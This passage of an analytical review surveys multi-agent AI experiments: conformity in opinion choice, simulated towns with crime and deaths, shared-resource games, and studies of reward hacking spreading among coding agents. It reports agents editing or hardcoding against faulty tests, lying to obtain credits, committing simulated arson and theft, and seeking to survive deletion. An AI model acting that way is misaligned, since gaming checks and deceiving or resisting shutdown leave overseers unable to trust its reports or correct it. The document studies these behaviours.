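*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in August 2026) describes a simpler experiment, without points or memory. The researchers gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z". They picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current opinion, listed under random names, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt neither asked for agreement nor rewarded it. The researchers kept swapping the two labels so that a preference for one letter would cancel out.

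Let *m* be the majority margin, the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone holds the first opinion. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is close to

*P*(*m*) = (1 + tanh(*b m*)) / 2

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and *b* measures the pull of the majority. If *b* is 0, the agent ignores the others and picks at random. If *b* is very large, it always joins the majority. Zou's model of opinion change also borrowed from the physics of magnets, and this formula is the one for how a single atom in the simplest model of a magnet responds to all the others.

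If the first opinion counts as +1 and the second as −1, the average choice of the next agent is 2*P* − 1, which equals tanh(*b m*). The margin tends to grow if this average is larger than the current margin, and to shrink if it is smaller.

| Present margin *m* | Average next choice if *b* = 0.8 | Average next choice if *b* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
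| 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

In the middle column, each choice is on average less one-sided than the group. Any majority therefore shrinks, and a large group stays close to an even split. The same happens for every *b* below 1, because tanh(*b m*) is always smaller than *m*. In the last column, a small majority grows until the margin reaches the solution of *m* = tanh(1.5 *m*), which is about 0.86. At that point, 93% of the agents hold one opinion and 7% hold the other. Which opinion the majority holds depends on chance events near the start.

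Full agreement requires a stronger pull (a higher *b*) than a lasting majority does. Even when everyone agrees, the next agent will dissent with probability (1 − tanh *b*)/2, or roughly e^(−2*b*). In a group of *N* agents, dissenters are rare only if *N* × e^(−2*b*) is below 1, so *b* must exceed about (ln *N*)/2. This threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. With *b* = 1.5, a group of more than about 20 agents would have a lasting majority but practically never become unanimous.

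The pull also weakens as groups grow. This is probably not because the models lose count, since they had no such trouble when simply counting in lists of the same length. Together, the two effects limit how many agents can readily agree: about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold for ready agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says that every model tested follows the same law, but the paper itself makes an exception of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

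Flint and colleagues found that large groups are more certain to reach a particular outcome, while De Marzo and colleagues found that large groups may never agree. The two findings are compatible because the agents had different information. In the naming game, each of Flint's agents saw five encounters regardless of the population's size, while De Marzo's agents had to read a list that grew with the group.

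### Who should claim the result

A computer scientist can point out that the pull *b* is a property of the model. Researchers can measure it by showing one copy a list of opinions that no other agent held, and two models in the same setting give different values. The naming game supports the technical explanation even more strongly. Flint and colleagues questioned a single model about 1,365 possible memories, then calculated what large populations would do using only its answers and a rule for who meets whom.

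But that calculation needed the rule for who meets whom, and changing the rule changed the winner from "she" to "he". With the model held constant, group size, starting opinions and the positions of committed agents also changed outcomes. A standard test of one agent, which starts with an empty memory, would also have missed the relevant part of the table. To choose which memories to test, a tester needs to know which ones agents will have, and that depends on the group. The results therefore fit the interactionist paradigm well. The effect of a sparse network is an interaction effect in the strict sense, because it reversed the winner between "she" and "he" for GPT-4o and for no other model.

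It is less clear whether these groups have norms in the sociological sense. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests that do not depend on what goes on inside the agents. Behaviour must become more uniform, the uniformity must depend on agents being able to reward or penalise each other, and similar groups must be able to settle on different behaviours. Small naming-game populations pass all three, but populations above the size at which one word always wins fail the third, because their history no longer affects the outcome. The paper calls such a result "social scaffolding", meaning that interaction maintains the behaviour but also determines what it will be.

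This suggests that a sociologist studying customs should look at small groups of agents, and that very large groups are easier to predict from the model and its meeting rule. This applies only to groups that start without a convention. In some cases, a large population that began with the losing word would also keep it.

Anagnou and Salge also note that the experimenters supplied the reason to agree. A payoff for matching is known to produce conventions, so the naming game shows that language models can sustain a convention, but it doesn't show what they would care about without the points. De Marzo's experiment partly avoids this objection because it offered no reward, but its agents fail the second test because they could not affect anything that mattered to one another.

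The mathematics in this work comes from physics, and physicists and mathematicians ran most of the experiments. In AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, De Marzo, a physicist, asks for help from sociology and social psychology as well as statistical physics. So far, sociology has mostly contributed the research question and the variables to change, such as group size, position and the presence of a determined minority.

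### From meaningless choices to harmful ones

Agreeing on a letter of the alphabet is harmless, and De Marzo told Öz that his results show only that "a basic ingredient is in place". His agents had no correct answer to find, no work to divide and nothing to lose. The word "misalignment" in the title of the group-size paper refers only to a mismatch between what single agents prefer and what the group chooses, whether or not anyone would object to the choice.

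The nearest link to conduct that people care about comes from an experiment with real opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs, most of them political. They added a term *h* for the model's own leaning:

*P*(*m*) = (1 + tanh(*b*(*m* + *h*))) / 2

Groups could now become stuck on the position their members leaned against. Fifty agents running Gemma 3 27B reliably chose "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 90% started with "biological sex classification", virtually every run ended with it. The researchers also added 35 stubborn agents to such a group and later removed them, and the group kept the opinion it had picked up. The remaining agents had no memory of the stubborn ones, whose influence persisted only through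 the majority they had created.

The equation shows how strong a preference the majority can override. With *b* = 1.5, a large group can get stuck on the side its members don't prefer, even if they would pick their preferred side up to about 60% of the time when shown an even split. With *b* = 3, that figure rises to 93%. So a model can look quite reliable in a neutral setting and still go along with a majority on the other side. The team estimates that Gemma could get stuck this way on more than 60% of the pairs, a Gemini model on about 60% and a GPT-5 model on about 30%.

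A strong enough leaning prevents the trap. The same Gemma agents always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", even after an invasion by 225 stubborn agents, and agents running the smaller Llama 3.1 8B never got stuck on the gender question. Developers train models to lean heavily against many harmful acts, so questions about those acts may resemble the energy question more than the alphabet question. The experiment was also a severe test, because agents saw only a list of names and opinions, with no arguments, and had to answer at once. The researchers turned off or minimized extended reasoning in the models that offered it, and a model that can think first may resist better.

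The mailboxes on OpenAI's message board spread much as a name does in the naming game. The attack on Hugging Face was different, because nearly all the agents that joined had a reason of their own. The influence of the majority might have added to that reason, but we can't infer how strong it is for a forbidden act from how strong it is for letters or political labels. To measure that, researchers would have to vary how many peers an agent sees committing the act and fit the same curve.

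Even then, a majority that refuses a harmful act does not make the group safe, because a single agent can do many kinds of damage. For example, a group of 1,000 agents with *b* = 1.5 and a leaning of 0.3 against the act settles firmly on refusing. That leaning is more than twice what is needed to keep the group from getting stuck on the act. Yet by the equation, about 2% of the agents, or some 23, still choose it at any moment.

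## Simulated towns and contests over scarce resources

In the convention experiments, agents that failed to agree lost at most some points. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, published by the startup Emergence AI in May 2026, describes a simulation in which agents could run out of energy and die. Five copies of the same simulated town, each with ten agents, ran for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of the four.

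### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World*, the research paper on the project (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), explains how a town works. Each agent has a job, such as risk researcher or community anchor, and starts with three credits. Its energy falls constantly, recharging costs credits, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. Every few days, the agents present their recent achievements and vote on who deserves new credits. They can also propose rules at the town hall, and any proposal that 70% of them support takes effect, even one to remove an agent.

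The agents had more than 120 tools. Most were for things like talking, blogging and research, but some were for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings. The agents' instructions called these acts crimes, but nothing in the town punished agents for committing them, and reporting a crime at the police station had no effect.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
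|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok | 0 (town died out in about 4 days) | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (town died out within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |

The Claude agents passed a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, which Emergence AI itself calls rubber-stamping. In the Grok town, agents were punching, threatening and robbing each other within 90 minutes of the first blow. The GPT-5-mini agents made proposals but never voted on them, and they neglected the actions they needed to survive.

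The Claude town was peaceful, but its agents were not especially honest, which the crime figures alone did not show. Akkil and colleagues had another model flag deceptive statements, then checked the flags against the town's financial records. They confirmed 18 cases in which Claude agents begged for credits by claiming to have none when they had some. The Grok town had four such cases and the Gemini town three. These are counts, not rates, and one false appeal sent to five agents counted as five cases.

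### Four models in one town

The mixed town had ten agents: two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes that the paper attributes to individual agents. The company's total is much higher, at 352, and the paper gives two figures for Flora's arson attacks, 28 and 56. The totals are rough, but this matters little because two agents committed such a large share of the crimes.

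Emergence AI drew most attention to the Claude agents, because they committed no crimes in their own town but three in the mixed one. One agent, Kade, committed all three on the tenth day, threatening Flora once and stealing from it twice after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice. The company concludes that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

The episode is weak evidence of learning. In the Claude town nobody burned Kade's home, so Kade had nothing to retaliate for. It might have reacted to arson the same way on its first day in either town. An experimenter could test this by having the software burn down Kade's home in an otherwise peaceful Claude town, before the agents have seen any crime. If Kade still steals from the supposed arsonist, provocation is enough to explain the thefts. If Kade steals only after ten days among Gemini agents, it becomes much more plausible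 that it picked up a norm from them.

The Grok agents changed far more, and for the better. Crimes made up 4.6% of their actions in the Grok town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that law-abiding neighbours restrained them. But not all the Grok agents had the same jobs in the two towns. The first fights in the Grok town involved Blackbox, Anchor and Flora, and in the mixed town Anchor and Flora ran on Gemini. A fairer comparison would use only the three characters that ran on Grok in both towns. Anyone could make it, because the company has released the logs.

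The Gemini agents Flora, Mira and Anchor had the same weights and lived in the same town, but crimes made up 7.8% of Flora's actions, 3.1% of Mira's and only 0.6% of Anchor's. The model therefore does not fully explain how the Gemini agents behaved. Anchor had the lowest rate even though its job description invites violence more openly than the others do, with an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and a mention of physical confrontations.

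Anchor behaved very differently in a later version of the town. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) rebuilt the town from the published prompts and logs and ran every agent on a newer Grok model. In this version, Anchor committed 90% of all crimes in one set of runs and 86% in another. The two versions have different rules, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests an interaction effect, in which one model acts on an aggressive job description that another largely ignores.

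Crime in the mixed town levelled off late in the run, by which time seven of the ten agents had died. Those deaths are a simpler possible explanation than the paper's suggestion that the agents may have developed restraint.

### One published run, and instructions that invite crime

Emergence AI says it ran each town several times, with different numbers but similar overall outcomes. It published figures for only one run of each, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues write that each town was run only once. In five runs of their own town with identical rules, the agents committed 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes, so a single run taken as representative could have come from anywhere in that range.

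The difference between no crimes in the Claude town and 683 in the Gemini town is probably too large to be due to chance. The finer comparisons are much less reliable, especially those that depend on three acts by one agent.

The company's report describes safety as "not a static model property but an ecosystem property", which is a causal claim about what determines safety, even though the company says it makes no causal claims about the models. The report ends by calling for formally verified safety systems, meaning software whose limits on agents have been mathematically proved, so the simulation is also an advertisement for a way of building AI. The outside team has an interest too, because it designed the protocol it tested in its version of the town.

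The models may also have treated the town as a story or a game, so the results may partly measure how readily each model plays a villain when invited to. The instructions list punching among the ways to gain influence, though they add that violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool limits its use to cases where "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which addresses the model as an actor playing a part. Hyland-Wood and colleagues don't count the crimes in their town as a failure of the model, because the crimes were "moves in a game".

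The results would still matter, since a model that is easily drawn into a role can do real damage if someone gives it real tools. But the crime counts would be weaker evidence of how agents behave at work. Researchers could rerun the towns with the same tools, described neutrally, and without job descriptions that ask for conflict. They could also replace arson with something an office agent might really do, such as deleting a colleague's files.

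In September 2026, the company published a second version with seven towns and staged shocks, such as phishing attacks and false information. *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, a Chinese news report by 杨, says that agents accepted a false story from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of them. When the agents thought that people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion. The vote resembles the phantom contact list episode in the AI Village, except that this group had a voting system through which an unchecked claim could get an agent "killed". Staged shocks improve the method if the experimenters also run the same town without the shock.

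### Seven agents and a limited resource

The towns had so many parts that it is hard to say which of them mattered. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), the physicist Neil Johnson describes an experiment in a much smaller world, where he could switch parts on and off. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to ask for a shared resource, such as a charging point for cars, that can serve *C* of them at once, where *C* ranges from 1 to 6. If no more than *C* agents ask, those that asked gain a point and the rest lose one. If more than *C* ask, the resource is overloaded, so those that asked lose a point and the rest gain one.

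The agents used small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. They barely count as AI agents in the usual sense, because the model never reads the rules or chooses an action. It receives a list of numbers showing how many agents asked in recent rounds, and it predicts the next number. Outside software then adds up the probabilities the model gave to the numbers from 0 to *C*. The sum, *P*, is in effect the model's forecast of the chance that there will be room. Each agent also has a disposition *p* between 0 and 1, and the software uses both numbers to set the agent's chance of asking:

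chance of asking = *pP* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *P*)

Suppose the model forecasts a 70% chance of room. An agent with *p* = 1 follows the forecast and asks with a probability of 70%. An agent with *p* = 0 does the opposite and asks with a probability of 30%. An agent with *p* = 0.5 asks with a probability of 50%, whatever the forecast.

Johnson varied four factors. "Nature" is whether the agents run on different models. "Nurture" is whether they adjust their dispositions in response to results, without changing the models' weights. "Culture" is whether they form groups, which he calls tribes after the factions in William Golding's *Lord of the Flies*. Scarcity is how small *C* is compared with the number of agents.

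When the agents could form tribes, they usually split within about 50 rounds into two opposing tribes of three and one agent on its own. One tribe followed the forecasts and the other bet against them. The software supplied the mechanism for this split by letting agents join others with similar dispositions and leave a tribe that did badly. Johnson had also spaced the starting dispositions evenly from 0 to 1, and the tribes consisted of the three highest and the three lowest, with the middle agent left alone. He got the same overall pattern of results from random starting dispositions, but he leaves open whether agents would form such groups without the added software.

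The effect of the tribes depended on how scarce the resource was. In a larger version with 15 agents, forming tribes reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when the resource could serve 40% of the agents, but increased it by 8.9 points when the resource could serve two-thirds of them. Both changes are relative to agents with the same mix of models and the same ability to learn, but no tribes. Tribes helped under scarcity because they broke up larger herds, while agents with a more plentiful resource coordinated better without them.

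Diversity and learning among the agents increased overload when the resource could serve fewer than about half of them, but brought overload close to zero when the resource was plentiful. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars the same cheap software, but with five stations it should pay for diverse models that learn.

The first half of that advice is less well supported than the second. Johnson's simplest agents don't use a language model's forecast. Each independently asks with a probability of exactly *C*/*N*, where *N* is the number of agents. Someone must know how many cars and stations there are to set that probability, but the learning agents receive neither number. They did poorly under scarcity, perhaps partly because they had to work more out for themselves. "Intelligence" in the paper's title is also a loose word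 for these differences, although Johnson reports that in related work with Dhwanil Mori, larger commercial models did worse than small ones in the same game.

He also found that some agents did very well when the group did badly. With only one place available, the tribal agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of rounds, while the resource was overloaded in about 92%. But an agent wins an overloaded round by holding back, so most of these wins must have gone to agents that stayed away and did not charge their batteries.

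### When copies choose alike

Identical agents don't have to behave identically, because each can make its own random choice. For example, if a resource can serve three of seven agents, and each agent asks for it with a probability of 3/7, then on average three agents will ask.

If the seven agents choose independently, four or more ask and overload the resource in about 35% of rounds. If they are copies that always choose alike, all seven ask and overload it in 3/7 of rounds (43%), and none ask in the other 57%, leaving it idle.

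The increase from 35% to 43% leaves out most of the harm. If an overloaded resource serves nobody, the independent agents average about 1.5 successful uses per round, while the copies get none because the number of them asking is never one the resource can serve.

The same calculation works for two tribes of three and a loner, if each tribe chooses as a single unit. The capacity also varies in the table, and each agent's chance of asking is always the capacity divided by seven.

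| Share of rounds with overload (illustrative) | Capacity 2 | Capacity 3 | Capacity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven independent agents | 32% | 35% | 36% |
| Two tribes of three and a loner | 49% | 39% | 33% |
| Seven copies that choose alike | 29% | 43% | 57% |

Johnson explains the crossover in his experiment by whether a tribe fits within the resource's capacity. With a capacity of two, a tribe overloads the resource whenever it asks for it. With a capacity of four, one tribe and the loner fit together, so overload happens only when both tribes ask at once.

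The overload rate is not enough on its own to measure how well a group shares a resource, because a group that never requested the resource would have an overload rate of zero. In the bottom row, where the capacity is two, the copies have the lowest overload rate in the table but never manage to use the resource.

Real copies will usually be somewhere between full independence and perfect agreement. Let *q* be each agent's chance of asking and ρ the correlation between any two agents' choices, from 0 for independent choices to 1 for identical ones. The variance of total demand is then

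*N* *q*(1 − *q*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets grows with the size of the group, so a slight correlation that hardly matters among seven agents can cause most of the variation in demand among a thousand. For example, if 1,000 agents each ask with probability 3/7 for a resource that can serve 500, average demand is about 429. If the agents are independent, demand typically varies by about 16 either way, and the resource is almost never overloaded. With a correlation of only 0.1, demand typically varies by about 157, and the resource is overloaded roughly a third of the time.

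Someone who tested one of these agents would find the same 3/7 chance in both cases, and would see the correlation only by comparing several agents in the same situation. The correlation is a property of the group, but shared weights and similar prompts can be enough to cause it. Anthropic's study of Claude agents found such correlated choices, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite this finding as a reason one poor decision tends to repeat across many agents.

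Correlation between agents' choices helps when they need to match, as in the naming game, and hurts when they need to spread out. The same copies could therefore look like good cooperators in one experiment and bad ones in the other, even if they "care" about the group equally in both. An engineer could reduce the correlation without changing the models by having ordinary software give each agent its own random number and telling the agent to act on it.

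### The donor game and its successors

Researchers have also compared models in tests of cooperation that are much simpler than a simulated town. In a donor game, one player can give up some of its resources so that another receives more, such as two units for each one given. The recipient usually meets a different player next, so it can't return the favour. Giving benefits the donor only if players treat others according to their past behaviour.

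In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had language models play a version of the game in which the population's strategies evolved. As Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise the results, cooperation depended on the model. The option to spend resources to punish others is a very simple institution. It helped one model's population keep cooperating, but its value varied by model.

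In 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that more capable models did not always cooperate more. They gave models a public goods game in which players could choose to join an institution that punished free-riders. Models that reason at length before answering often stayed out of it and left the contributing to others, whereas some models without such reasoning joined and cooperated.

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested whether agents would use a shared resource sparingly enough for it to last, using 15 models in three scenarios. The resource collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the resource was also scarce in the two combinations where it lasted.

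### What caused the towns to collapse

Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the original logs that the agents' deaths in the simulated towns appeared to come from lack of energy. Crime doesn't fit the results as an explanation, because the Gemini agents committed 683 crimes and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed two and all died.

Their own version of the town supports this. In three runs, the software refused every attempted crime, but in one of those runs only three of the ten agents survived. Agents in these early runs kept working but stopped recharging, and died with credits they could have spent on it. The same pattern appears in the original logs. The team then made several repairs to the software, including one that automatically recharged any agent that ran out of energy but had credits left. After that, none of the five runs without crime collapsed.

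So at least some of the agents starved although they had the means to feed themselves. A technical explanation is enough for those deaths, since the agents failed to keep up a routine task over a long run. Scarcity mattered in the limited sense that agents needed energy to live. But all five of the original towns began with the same resources, and the company didn't vary how many credits were available, so its results can't show whether richer towns would have survived. Johnson did vary scarcity separately, and found that whether diversity, learning and tribes helped or hurt depended on it.

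The results don't separate the effect of institutions from the effect of the model. The Claude town made the most rules and lost nobody, but every town started with the same constitution and town hall, and how much the agents used them depended on which model they ran on and how long they stayed alive to vote. The Gemini town added fewer articles than the mixed town but had seven more survivors. To test the institutions separately, researchers could give new GPT-5-mini agents the Claude town's finished constitution on the first day, and put Claude agents in a town without a town hall.

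Model composition, the one thing the company deliberately changed, remains the best-supported explanation of why the five towns differed. But an agent's model alone doesn't explain whether it survived in the mixed town. All the Claude and Gemini agents survived in their own towns, and all the Grok and GPT-5-mini agents died in theirs. If agents had fared the same way in the mixed town, five would have survived. Only three did, so at least two Claude or Gemini agents died there.

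Researchers can't tell from one run whether the two Claude agents' neighbours were responsible. They could keep the Claude agents in place, replace the three Gemini agents with agents running another model, and repeat both versions of the town often enough to compare survival rates. They would also need to record how each agent died, because relations between agents would help explain a death if neighbours had robbed the agent or voted it out, but not if it had forgotten to recharge.

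## Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Emergence AI concluded from three crimes by one agent that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. In autumn 2026, researchers tested the same idea on thousands of agents and controlled what those agents saw their peers do.

Two of the studies used programming problems in which one of the tests is wrong, so a program that follows the instructions cannot pass them all. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) gives the example of a program that has to recognise leap years. Under the calendar rule in the instructions, 1900 was not a leap year, but one test passes only if the program says it was. An honest agent can leave that test failing or report the mistake. An agent that gets every test to pass must have edited the tests or tailored its program to them, and the researchers count both as cheating.

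### From 4% to 94%

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. About 80% ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

Only 7% of Luna agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds, with a shared file of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software marked a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted the cheats and rejected the honest work. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

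Those two figures probably exaggerate how much the example mattered. Agents in this experiment saw a cheat if a teammate had already cheated on the same problem, and a problem that tempts one agent will tend to tempt the next. In a later experiment, Vaid avoided this difficulty by choosing how many accepted cheats the file contained. The share of Luna agents that cheated rose from 44% with no accepted cheats to 96% with one. For the older GPT-4.1 it rose from 9% to 86%, and for GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and all 84 of its agents that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test.

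### Imitation or a norm

The technical explanation is imitation. Language models readily pick up methods from examples in their prompt, and a teammate's cheat was an example of how to pass a test that every correct program failed.

The sociological explanation is that agents learned from the file what the group tolerated. Social psychologists distinguish a descriptive norm, which is what members of a group do, from a norm of approval, which is what the group or whoever is in charge of it tolerates. People follow a rule less reliably when they see someone break it and get approval for it.

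An accepted cheat shows an agent how to cheat and suggests that others cheat and that cheating is approved, so the 94% fits either explanation. Vaid also showed some agents a cheat without any approval, and gave others only a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. The table combines results for Luna from three experiments.

| Share of Luna agents that cheated | No cheat in view | Teammate's cheat in view |
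|---|---|---|
| No sign of approval | 6% (4 of 68) | 64% (54 of 84) |
| Sign of approval | 44% (30 of 68) | 96% (81 of 84) |

The comparison is rough, partly because the agents in the lower left cell worked alone. But approval raised cheating by 38 points when there was no cheater to imitate, and an example of cheating raised it by 58 points when nobody had approved it, so neither imitation nor a norm of approval can explain the whole table on its own.

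However, the sentence about acceptance may not work as a norm. It defines success for an agent, and developers train coding models partly by rewarding them for passing tests. A model could respond to that definition without treating anything as permitted.

It is also unclear whether the example works as a descriptive norm, by showing agents what others do, or just as a method, by showing them how to cheat. If it works as a norm, it should matter who wrote the cheat. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the file presented it as a teammate's work, but 72 of 84 also copied it when the file presented it as their own earlier attempt. In another experiment, attributing cheating code to an accepted teammate made no difference. A norm should also grow stronger as more members follow it, but Terra's rate rose from 17% to 58% with one cheat and only to 68% with three. That pattern fits a method,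 because an agent needs to see a method only once to use it.

Disapproval reduced copying but did not stop it. When the file recorded that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. Approval had a larger effect when someone had objected. After an honest teammate had warned the team about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the file had no label, and 82% if it was marked as accepted.

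Some agents may not have realised that they were copying a cheat. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 86% to 44%, so some agents had perhaps believed that the test was right because they had seen the accepted code.

Vaid also looked for signs of permission in the internal activity of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating is allowed). The model scored 0.49 when it was shown an accepted cheat and 0.35 when the same cheat had no label. The higher score for the accepted cheat fits the norm explanation, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

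News of a punished violation also helps separate the explanations, because simple imitation predicts that any example of rule-breaking will encourage more. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models, each working alone as a purchasing assistant. A regulation required suppliers to hold an environmental certificate for large purchases, and certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when it read that a peer had been fined. Imitation alone can't explain that rise, but either a norm or a calculation that a fine had become more likely could. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, though the effect was statistically significant in only two models.

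A manager's permission had a more general effect. When the manager had authorised the assistant to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine level.

### A teammate who confesses

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty took their hypothesis from criminology. In 1947, the sociologist Edwin Sutherland argued that people learn both crime and the excuses for it from their companions. This is hard to test in people because they choose their friends, but an experimenter can assign agents to peers at random.

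Ozer and colleagues put 1,260 agents into 420 teams, each with a scripted teammate. In some teams, the scripted teammate admitted to cheating and added, "Everyone does it with these broken suites". In others, it said it had left the faulty test failing and explained this in its report. In the rest, it said nothing. Each agent had a different problem, so none could reuse a teammate's code.

| Share of agents that cheated | Honest teammate | Silent teammate | Cheating teammate |
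|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45% | 78% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73% | 78% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 73% | 83% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All seven models | 56% | 63% | 66% |

On average, the confession raised cheating by only three points, far less than an accepted cheat did in Vaid's experiments. One reason is that many agents had already chosen whether to cheat before the teammate confessed. In 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had already written a program that passed the faulty test, and none of its agents read the message. The instructions may help explain why so many agents cheated without encouragement. They included the rule that a task is accepted when all tests pass, nearly the same sentence that raised cheating from 6% to 44% among Luna agents. They also forbade editing the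 tests but did not explicitly forbid tailoring code to them.

DeepSeek agents usually tried an honest solution first. Their cheating rate was 53 points higher after a teammate's confession than after a teammate's honest report. They could have imitated the method the teammate described, but they had no code to copy.

Agents also picked up the teammate's excuse that everyone cheats. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% called it normal or common practice after a teammate confessed, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. From a single message, one Kimi agent concluded that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", meaning to write the expected answer into the program. The message combined a confession, a method and a claim about what everyone does, so the experiment can't show which of the three mattered. Testing a teammate that confesses without claiming that everyone cheats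 would help to separate them.

### One hundred agents and a shared library

Six researchers at Google DeepMind came across cheating while studying how agents collaborate, and published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* in September 2026. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the set-up. All 100 agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each had its own mathematical persona. They had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. They could post on a public board, send direct messages and read a shared library. Every agent's prompt forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt to bypass verification.

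The system copied every submission that passed the automatic grader into the library for all the agents to study. Cheats that fooled the grader therefore appeared alongside the genuine proofs, and cheating spread through the library. The Next Web reports that 9% of the agents were exploiters, 5% were converts to cheating, 24% were whistleblowers and 62% were unaware of the cheating.

A library entry was both an example and a mark of approval, so the case study does not show whether agents cheated because they were imitating others or because they were following a norm. The researchers could test this by having the grader accept cheats as before but adding only properly checked proofs to the library, or by leaving the cheats in the library and labeling them invalid.

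If 62 agents were unaware of the cheating, then 38 knew about it. Of those, 24 objected and 14 took part. All 38 ran the same model under the same prohibition, so the difference in their behavior must come from something else, such as their personas, the conjectures they were working on, the messages they had read, or chance.

### Agents that report cheating

Whistleblowing here means only that an agent told someone about another agent's cheating, whatever led it to do so. It did not end the cheating in the DeepMind swarm. Vaid notes that the agents reported the cheat to the collective but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

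How often agents report a peer depends on the model. In teams where a teammate confessed, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reported the teammate to the user in 87% to 97% of their final reports, and no other model did so in more than 20%. Reporting was easy in this experiment because every agent had to write a final report anyway. Only two agents, both running Claude Opus, confronted the teammate in the chat and urged it to tell its own user.

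Ozer and colleagues also told half the teams that a human auditor would review the chat. The share of agents that discussed their tasks, which the instructions forbade, rose from 3.2% to 6.3%, although the researchers had expected it to fall. Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test and several addressed "the team lead", so the agents may have treated the auditor as someone to report to. None of the agents that cheated together before the Hugging Face attack told a human, but their setting was too different for a direct comparison.

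### When one cheat becomes many

Whether cheating grows in a group also depends on how much honest work there is to copy. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated, then gave the code those models wrote to other models as reference material for new problems. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% of its submissions after seeing three examples and in 85% after ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%, but when it failed and retried with feedback from the tests, it cheated roughly 15% to 25% of the time.

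Opus 4.7 adopted a different trick, which looked less like ordinary testing code, in under 20% of submissions. Both tricks had passed the same check, so approval does not explain the difference. The form of the example probably explains it, although the code for the two tricks also came from different models.

Hu and colleagues worked out when a few cheats will multiply. Suppose each agent sees *k* earlier submissions that passed, and a small share *x* of these are cheats. The chance that an agent sees a cheat is then about *kx*. Let θ be the chance that an agent cheats after seeing one, and *u* the chance that an agent succeeds without seeing any. New cheats appear in about *kx*θ of attempts, and about *u* of attempts pass, so the next share of cheats is approximately

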